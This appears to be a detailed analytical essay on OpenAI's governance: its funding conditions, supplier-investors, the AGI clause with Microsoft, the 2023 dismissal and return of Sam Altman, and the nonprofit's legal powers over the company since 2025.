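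Some of the money in the 2026 round also comes with conditions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. Of Amazon's money, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, which Heise's *Record Funding* identifies as AGI. The planned public offering has already slipped to 2027. If the board postponed it again to deal with a safety problem, it would also postpone the $35 billion, unless OpenAI reached AGI first.

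### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Training and running large models takes enormous numbers of chips, and for years OpenAI got most of its computing from Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that Altman once told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. The chapter adds that a substantial portion of Microsoft's investment is believed to have consisted of cloud computing credits. Microsoft could therefore hurt OpenAI by withholding either cash or computing.

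OpenAI has since reduced its dependence on any single supplier. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business (OpenAI, 2025). In 2026, OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, and Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in return (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The arrangement with Nvidia covers three gigawatts for running models and two for training them (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*).

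Having several suppliers makes it harder for one of them to stop OpenAI's work. But Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are investors as well as suppliers, so if the directors slowed the company down, their stakes in OpenAI would be worth less and it would need fewer chips and servers. Cutting off supplies would also now be expensive for a supplier. Microsoft would risk its income from commercial arrangements with OpenAI, which came to $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to techstock01.

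### The board's power to declare AGI

The nonprofit's board once had the power to end Microsoft's existing licenses and other commercial terms by deciding that OpenAI had attained AGI. When OpenAI took Microsoft's first investment in 2019, it offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", which left AGI itself outside the deal. In a 2023 column that Willison quotes, the financial writer Matt Levine imagined the board using this power together with the cap on investors' profits. It would write investors a check for their capped returns, say goodbye and go back to running OpenAI for humanity.

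Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration of AGI. OpenAI could also use the possibility of one in negotiations. In 2023, however, the two companies agreed on a definition that greatly narrowed the directors' discretion. As Willison recounts, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, the $100 billion mentioned above. The directors could therefore have withheld AGI from Microsoft only after OpenAI had built something able to pay Microsoft in full. A system that met the Charter's definition, by outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, would not have counted if it could not generate those profits, however dangerous it was.

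In October 2025 the directors lost the final say on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Six months later, declaring AGI stopped affecting the terms OpenAI had announced for Microsoft's license and revenue share.

| Period | Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | What happens to Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, from 2023 under the profit-based definition | Licenses and other commercial terms end |
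| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, the revenue share and access to confidential research methods end, but the license to models and products runs through 2032 |
| Since 27 April 2026 | The announced license and revenue terms do not depend on it | A non-exclusive license runs through 2032, and OpenAI pays a capped share of revenue through 2030 |

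In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft still said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The payments are 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, up to an undisclosed total. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, which is probably right for the license and the payments. But the April announcement does not mention the expert panel or Microsoft's access to research methods, so a verified declaration of AGI may still have some effect there.

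In these negotiations, OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's license stopped being exclusive. Fortune also reported that the October 2025 agreement lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from 2019. These gains are mainly commercial. The old clause let directors withhold the most powerful technology from the largest outside investor if they thought humanity needed that, but Microsoft now keeps its license to models that qualify as AGI, with what OpenAI calls "appropriate safety guardrails".

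According to a September report on OpenAI's compliance with the attorneys general's agreements (Not For Private Gain, 2026), Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he was right, the directors lost this power in the year they would first have had a reason to use it. Amazon's $35 billion may also become payable when OpenAI reaches AGI, so a declaration of AGI, which would once have taken away an investor's rights, could now bring in money.

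### Employees as "superstakeholders"

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to lose their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a company because it plans to run the company more profitably but more harmfully. A small shareholder may dislike the harm, but one person's shares won't decide the outcome, so the shareholder sells. Directors who want to stay in control anticipate the takeover and adopt the harmful strategy themselves. Hart and Zingales suggest protecting a company by moving power from shareholders to the board, which could resemble the board of a charitable foundation.

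OpenAI had already given its shareholders little power, but the Harvard chapter argues that this protected it against the wrong people. OpenAI had also given equity to employees and to Microsoft, whose contributions it could not do without. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". A company can keep operating when someone who only owns shares sells them, but it may not if the engineers who know how to train its models leave.

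Equity also changes what employees want. Staff who receive only a salary usually prefer a cautious employer, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Valuable shares let them profit from success, and AI researchers can easily find other work after a failure. In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

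When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, outside investors began to withdraw from a planned purchase of employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Employees who threatened to resign unless Altman returned therefore had a financial reason to do so. The chapter's account of what happened is admittedly speculative. Employees may also have trusted Altman, disliked the way the board acted or believed that the mission needed the company to survive. Any of these motives would have produced the same threat, so the episode shows that employees had power over the board but not that money was their main motive.

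The chapter considers ways to pay employees and suppliers without creating this pressure. A company could grant employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted toward profit might score it generously. Such grants also usually pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear, and few employees would accept a job that made them wait decades for their shares.

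A company could also borrow cash to pay people. The chapter describes bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap debt that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake. Shareholders would then lose money if they pushed the board away from the mission. But OpenAI needs tens of billions of dollars, and few people with that much money would lend it on such terms.

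If the company sells shares to the public, it will also have scattered shareholders like those in Hart and Zingales's original model. A hostile bidder still could not gain control just by buying these shareholders' stock, because the nonprofit appoints the directors through its Class N shares, but this does not protect the board against pressure from employees who can leave.

### The nonprofit as a large investor

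The nonprofit itself now has a large financial stake in the company. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with interests in the company worth about $167 billion, according to its tax filing, as reported by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was stock and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The nonprofit was then the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, with nearly all its wealth in one company.

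If the directors held back a profitable model because it was dangerous, and the share price fell by 10%, the nonprofit's stock would lose about $14 billion in value, based on the year-end figures. That is more than 300 times the $41 million the nonprofit gave away in 2025, and more than half of the $25 billion it has committed to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI. The directors could reasonably point out that the money would have paid for medical research and saved lives.

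OpenAI presents the connection as an advantage. Its stated aim is that "mission and commercial success advance together", and Taylor describes a nonprofit with a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. This is convincing for many decisions. A model that helps doctors diagnose disease earns revenue, benefits patients and raises the value of the stock that funds more medical research. A disaster would probably bring the company that caused it lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, so a long-term investor has some reason to care about safety.

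Shareholders' interests can still differ from humanity's, because shareholders do not bear all the harm an accident causes. If a release has a small chance of killing millions of people, shareholders can lose at most what they invested. The victims would lose far more, and most of them own no shares. Directors can therefore learn little from a fall in the stock price about whether a delay was good for humanity, though they can use it to calculate exactly how much the nonprofit has lost.

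When the company's directors decide safety matters, the mission-only rule bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests. But the rule may not remove this conflict. Directors could count the nonprofit's wealth as part of the mission because it can be used to benefit humanity. Protecting that wealth also protects every other shareholder's, so directors could end up serving investors' interests without any threat from them.

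The capped-profit system also created a conflict of interest. The nonprofit was paid last, so it stood to gain most if the company became immensely profitable, which could have encouraged directors to gamble on that outcome. The warrant preserves some of that incentive because it pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold. But the nonprofit's ordinary stock also exposes it to every smaller rise and fall, including those that follow a single delayed release.

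The nonprofit could reduce the conflict by selling some of its stock and buying other assets. Its right to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares, so in principle it could sell ordinary stock without losing control. It would give up future gains on the stock it sold, but a fall in OpenAI's share price would threaten less of its charitable work. Spending the money faster would have a similar effect. In March 2026 the nonprofit announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is less than 1% of its holdings, according to Not For Private Gain, whereas a private foundation would have to spend 5%.

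## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

The nonprofit's directors have used their power to dismiss a chief executive only once, against Altman. The company's largest investor and nearly all its employees opposed the decision. A law firm later confirmed that the directors had acted within their legal authority, but Altman still returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

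### A majority on a board of six

Three of the six directors that autumn were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. A majority required four votes, so the outsiders could dismiss Altman only if an executive joined them.

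Ilya Sutskever explained his reasons for voting to dismiss Altman on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Part of it is online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd all left the board in 2023, for separate reasons. The directors always had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they had the votes only after these departures.

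Three of the four directors who voted for the dismissal had no shares to lose. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) stated that the independent directors held no equity, but did not say the same of Brockman. Sutskever testified that he had equity when he left the company in 2024, though his lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. Altman had no direct stake, but he confirmed in court that he had an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

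### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They excluded Brockman from the meeting and removed him as chairman. They expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Brockman, whom Fan and Nguyen cite, no manager except Murati had known in advance.

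In its public announcement, the board said that it had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. The announcement gave no example of what Altman had said or concealed.

By Saturday, investors were pushing for Altman's return, and the press reported that the directors were discussing it. According to Sutskever, Toner also told the board that weekend about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both. He did not know which side had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, joined a call with the board. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended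 quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Murati returned to her old job. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, as Fortune (2023) reported.

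On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" and told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, while other reports give 745 from 770, both more than 95% of the staff. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

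Many of these employees were waiting to sell shares to Thrive Capital, and the sale was in doubt as long as Altman was gone.

The two sides agreed late on Tuesday, and Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers.

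The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not return to the board, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, although the employees' letter had also asked for Taylor. Only the directors could appoint their successors, so they still had bargaining power after losing the staff's support.

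### What the directors said about Altman

Toner gave the fullest public account of the directors' reasons in May 2024, on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. By her account, the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. She said he also gave them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these were working. After she co-wrote a research paper that he disliked, she said, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

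In October 2023 two executives described their experiences with Altman to the board. Toner said they used the phrase "psychological abuse", sent screenshots and did not believe he could change. The directors talked it over for several weeks. They told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them once he suspected anything.

Some of Toner's examples are stronger than others. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post that checks her claims one by one, points out that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to software developers since March 2022. Altman said OpenAI had expected little from ChatGPT's launch and had discussed its broader release plans with the board. Nobody has identified a rule that he broke. But Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme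 concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis was not among the four directors who dismissed Altman, but she is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

OpenAI said that it had put the Startup Fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, and that he had no financial interest in it. Even if that is true, he should have told the directors about the fund.

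The attempt to remove Toner is harder to judge. Her paper had compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". According to the blog post, the evidence is inconclusive because every source except Toner was anonymous. Sutskever also objected to the paper. He testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave. But Toner's complaint was that Altman had lied about a colleague's opinion, which would be serious even if most of the board had wanted her to go.

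The main participants testified under oath in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about lying, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers, according to Piedmont Exedra. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her explanation of why this mattered to a charity's board, which was that "our mandate was to be able to oversee the for-profit underneath us". The directors had stopped believing the chief executive, who was their main source of information about the company.

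Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She also said he set executives against each other and undermined her. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, who had asked him for supporting evidence. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

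The four witnesses agreed, but they were not independent sources. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he did not check with Lightcap. Sutskever had named several people the directors might want to speak to, but he knew of no discussion about contacting them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not interviewed the people involved himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

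### The disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo

The most specific safety accusation involves GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced eleven days before the dismissal. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to Murati, Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. She then checked with Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer. At her deposition, a lawyer asked her whether Altman had told her the truth, and she answered "No", TechYes (2026) reported. McCauley gave the same account and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to Sarkari Forms.

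Sutskever had included the episode in his memo under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, he conceded that he had never spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had learned nothing since then that changed his view of Altman, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

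Murati's testimony is direct evidence that Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion to her. It does not establish the more serious charge that OpenAI released a model without a required safety review, and Sutskever could not confirm that charge either. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, to assume that both had happened. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe.

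That answer is right about the directors' position, because a false statement that the lawyers had waived a review would keep outside directors from asking further questions. But Murati said Altman made the statement to her, and the directors learned of it from a memo whose author had not verified it.

### Altman's answers and the WilmerHale review

Altman denies misleading the board. In 2024 he said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked if he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman said, "I do not think so," DW reported. According to The Mendocino Voice, Molo also listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had sworn that Altman lied to or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but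 did not agree with it.

The closest thing to an independent judgment came from WilmerHale, a law firm that the two new directors, Taylor and Summers, hired in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and that their public statement accurately described the decision and their reasons. It found that concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors did not cause the dismissal. The directors believed that removing Altman would ease management problems and did not expect it to destabilize the company. They acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale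 concluded that the dismissal was within the directors' "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding is narrower than it may sound, because a chief executive's conduct can give a board good reason to dismiss him without obliging it to do so. The summary does not state whether Altman lied or whether the directors were right to stop trusting him. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

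OpenAI did not publish a full report, and Toner and McCauley objected in The Economist. Companies often keep internal investigations private, but here the public had to rely on a summary from a board that had just expressed full confidence in Altman and was giving him back his seat. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

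In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was adding three directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline could give directors another source of information about the company, though Toner said that many employees had been afraid to oppose Altman.

### Did money defeat the board?

Altman may have returned because people with economic stakes overturned a lawful decision. The timing supports this explanation. Investors began pressing for his return within a day, Microsoft offered the staff jobs within three days, and employees were about to sell shares whose price depended on the outcome. This fits the Harvard chapter's account of employees as "superstakeholders". McCauley testified that the board reversed course when the staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the old arrangement.

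Money explains how the employees and investors could exert so much force, but not fully why nearly everyone joined in. Toner acknowledged that some employees stood to make a lot from the share sale, but thought that others loved their team, wanted to keep their jobs or cared about the work. Some feared retaliation if Altman returned and they had not supported him. They had also heard that the only alternative to his immediate return, with a board of his choosing, was the destruction of the company. McCauley had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

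Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Altman's return had seemed the best way to keep the company from disintegrating. Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing the employees' letter, and said he had not been worried about his equity. Witnesses have reasons to present their motives favorably, and Sutskever's stake has since risen in value. Campbell later worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than the old ones.

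Whether the company needed saving depended on how many employees would leave. An employee who expected 5% of the staff to go could safely stay, but one who expected 95% to go would be staying at a company that could no longer train its models. Each new signature made a mass departure more likely, and Microsoft's offer meant that signing carried little risk. An employee could therefore have wanted Altman gone and still signed.

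### Would better preparation have saved the decision?

Another explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and said this was because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had no permanent successor ready, and the person they chose as interim chief executive wanted Altman back. They had accused Altman of lacking candor, then declined to tell the public or the staff what he had done.

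The directors acted in secret because Altman, who was also a director, could have tried to win over one of the four votes, and he had powerful friends outside the company. Much of the evidence also came from Murati, so publishing it would have exposed her just as she was taking over. But secrecy was useful mainly before the vote. In the five days afterwards, employees had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew or accept a one-sentence accusation against him, and the directors did little to help them decide.

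Murati's conduct is the best reason to doubt that a fuller explanation would have been enough. She had supplied most of the screenshots, and Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters. Although she knew far more about the accusations than the rest of the staff, she asked the directors for a fuller justification, signed the letter and wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If she put the company's survival first despite knowing the evidence, colleagues who read it might well have done the same.

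Better preparation could still have changed what Murati feared. The directors could have interviewed the witnesses, agreed on a successor who was willing to stay and prepared an account to give the staff within hours. Fewer employees might then have expected a collapse. The directors could not have prepared Microsoft in the same way, because Altman would probably have found out if they had warned Nadella.

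### Candor and safety

The evidence mostly suggests that the board dismissed Altman over honesty rather than in a fight over safety between cautious directors and investors. The board's announcement, the WilmerHale summary and Toner's testimony all give this reason, and Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, Toner called "totally false" the widely repeated story that researchers had alarmed the board with a letter about a breakthrough called Q*. The directors knew about the research but had received no such letter.

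The episode is a poor test of whether the board could put humanity ahead of profit in a particular decision, because the directors' quarrel with Altman was about what he had told other people, not about holding back a model that investors wanted to sell. This also helps explain why the staff were unmoved. Employees who might have accepted a delay to a dangerous model had no obvious reason to risk their jobs over such a quarrel.

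However, candor and safety are hard to separate. One of Toner's complaints was that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. McCauley worried about weak oversight because, she said, the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The directors may have dismissed Altman over his candor because they expected to need accurate information for a later decision about safety. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not cause the dismissal, since the directors had no particular dangerous product in mind.

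A dispute about candor also does not explain the weekend's talks with Anthropic, since directors who only wanted a more truthful chief executive had no need to consider handing the company to a competitor. OpenAI's lawyer pointed to Toner's past work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. That connection raises a fair question about whether independence from investors is enough. But Sutskever did not testify that Toner stood to gain from a merger, and a director who took the Charter seriously could have seen merging with a safety-conscious rival as a way to serve the mission without Altman.

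### When the staff can take the work elsewhere

The directors had the power to dismiss Altman but could not stop employees from following him. At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if he did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

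Toner's answer follows from the nonprofit's purpose, which could require the directors to let the company fail. A board that would never let the company fail could not credibly threaten to do so. But destroying OpenAI would not have stopped its work, because Microsoft's offer meant that the same researchers could have continued it at Microsoft, which owed its duties to stockholders and had no charity controlling it.

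An illustrative calculation shows how this could lead loyal directors to give in. Suppose they rate the outcomes for humanity on a scale from 0 to 10. A new chief executive with the staff still in place scores 10, Altman's return under a new board scores 7, and the staff's departure to Microsoft scores 1. If *q* is the probability that the staff leave, holding firm is better only when

10 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* > 7

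which requires *q* to be less than one third. With more than 95% of the employees threatening to go and jobs waiting for them, few directors would have put it that low.

The result depends heavily on how bad the directors thought Altman's return would be. If they had scored it 2 instead of 7, holding firm would have been better as long as *q* was below eight ninths (about 89%). Directors who believed that Altman's leadership endangered humanity could have held firm despite the employees' threat to leave, while those who thought him untrustworthy but manageable had good reason to settle, especially once he had agreed to stay off the board and accept an investigation.

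The directors settled before the employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was tested, so nobody knows whether it was a bluff. Moving hundreds of people would have taken time, and some might have changed their minds once the share sale collapsed or Shear offered them a reason to stay.

Delaying a model would be easier for the board in some respects than dismissing the chief executive. The chief executive might stay, so employees would have no leader to follow to another company, and the directors could give a reason that many of the staff would respect. But if the chief executive opposed the delay, the directors would eventually have to threaten dismissal to enforce it, and both sides would know that Altman had returned after the board dismissed him in November 2023.

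## The nonprofit's legal powers over the company since 2025

When the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, the nonprofit managed the company directly. Since October 2025, the company has had its own board. The nonprofit chooses that board's directors and can veto a small number of specified company actions. OpenAI had originally proposed to leave the nonprofit with neither power.

### How the nonprofit kept control

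Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work. The nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder, unable to choose the company's directors or stop a release.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing OpenAI's intentions on 9 October 2024, after news reports about a conversion. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

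The April 2025 open letter Not for Private Gain urged both attorneys general to stop the plan, mainly over concerns about enforcement. It argued that as long as the nonprofit controlled the company, the people in charge of AGI owed the public a duty that the attorneys general could enforce. Under the plan, they would owe the public no such duty, and only shareholders could sue them. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that certain safeguards kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and the letter also asked why those safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

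OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI may also have had a defensive motive. In February, Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, and the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could help fend off an unsolicited takeover, as Not for Private Gain later noted. Such rights protect the nonprofit's board members whether or not they put humanity first.

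The announcement left open what "control" would mean. Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May, pointing out that a controlling shareholder can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject major transactions the directors propose, but does not run the corporation. The letter also argued that replacing directors might achieve little. If a PBC director decided that profit outweighed the mission in a particular case, the nonprofit could appoint a successor, who would have the same duty to balance interests and might have to make the same choice.

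That argument is only partly right, because a PBC's directors need not maximize stockholder value, as the MPower ruling later confirmed. A successor who cared more about the mission could lawfully give it more weight, but the nonprofit could not order them to. To close this gap, the letter asked for a certificate of incorporation that made the mission the primary duty of the company's directors and officers in every decision. It also asked that the nonprofit keep at least its existing powers, including the power to dismiss executives.

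In a letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers promised that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors, the power to remove them "at any time, for any reason", and consent rights over a sale or a change of mission. But the lawyers described the directors' duty as the ordinary balancing of interests, and presented the resulting "accountability to investors" as an advantage.

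Before the deal closed, OpenAI went a little further and stated that the mission must always guide safety decisions. That still allowed directors to take profit into account. The final agreements of 27 and 28 October bar them from doing so in safety and security decisions. The investors' deadline may have helped the attorneys general secure this stricter rule, because OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars if the talks continued past the end of the year.

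### Appointing and removing directors

The nonprofit's power over the company's board comes from its Class N stock. Paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the nonprofit's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors and "the power and authority", without the word "sole", to remove them.

Shareholders other than the nonprofit can also remove directors. Not for Private Gain, citing Article V of the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that this takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. These other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's lawyers had not mentioned this shareholder power in May.

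It would be hard to use against the nonprofit's wishes. Suppose that every ordinary share carries one vote and that the nonprofit votes its 22.5% against a removal. The other shareholders have 77.5% of the votes and need 66.7%, so about 86% of them would have to agree:

66.7 ÷ 77.5 ≈ 0.86

If Microsoft also voted against the removal, only 54.2% of the votes would be left and the attempt would fail. On a board of nine, shareholders could remove at most three directors a year, and the nonprofit alone would choose the replacements. Investors could therefore remove a director for putting safety first, but they could not install one they preferred. The threat of removal might still influence a director who wanted to stay.

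Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce news report on an analysis by Musk's expert witness David Schizer. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Eight of the company's nine directors are not employees, so a dismissal needs six votes and three directors can block it.

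The 2023 vote to dismiss Altman would have passed under this rule. All three outside directors voted for it, and Sutskever's vote, which was decisive at the time, would not have counted. The nonprofit could also get around the rule if a majority of its board voted to remove company directors who refused to dismiss a chief executive and appoint others who would. But this would take at least two steps instead of one, which would give the chief executive's supporters more time to organize.

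The nonprofit has these powers only while it holds the Class N stock. Under paragraph 2, its own board decides whether to give that stock up.

### Six vetoes and 21 days' notice

The company needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate that states the mission;
- sell the business or its material assets, or agree to another transaction that the certificate treats as a liquidation;
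- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that can vote in elections of directors;
- amend its certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

These vetoes block the usual ways of taking control from a shareholder, such as issuing new voting stock or merging the company into one with different rules. The restriction on new voting stock exempts Class B shares issued in acquisitions. The memorandum does not define Class B voting rights, but the exemption suggests that Class B holders have some say over directors, perhaps through the shareholder vote to remove them.

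The nonprofit can use its vetoes to stop changes, but not to make the company act, for example by increasing the budget for safety research or helping a safer rival. The vetoes also don't cover new ordinary shares, lobbying or contracts with governments.

Paragraph 13 gives the nonprofit one right to make demands of the company, which must provide staff, research, models and other support free of charge when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for the mission. If they disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle, a director who doubted the managers' account of a model could use this right to obtain the model and engineers to examine it. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the details.

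The nonprofit must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or an amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. The same notice is required before either organization's headquarters leaves California. Delaware has a similar right to notice, but not of a headquarters move. California can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed.

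Notice gives officials time to object but no veto, so they would have to persuade the directors or go to court. The notice requirement also covers less than the nonprofit's vetoes do. For example, it does not require the nonprofit to tell either attorney general before approving new governance guidelines for the company.

### The mission-only rule

On most matters, the company's directors have a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance the mission against other interests. On "safety and security issues", however, paragraph 8 of California's memorandum requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns or any other interest.

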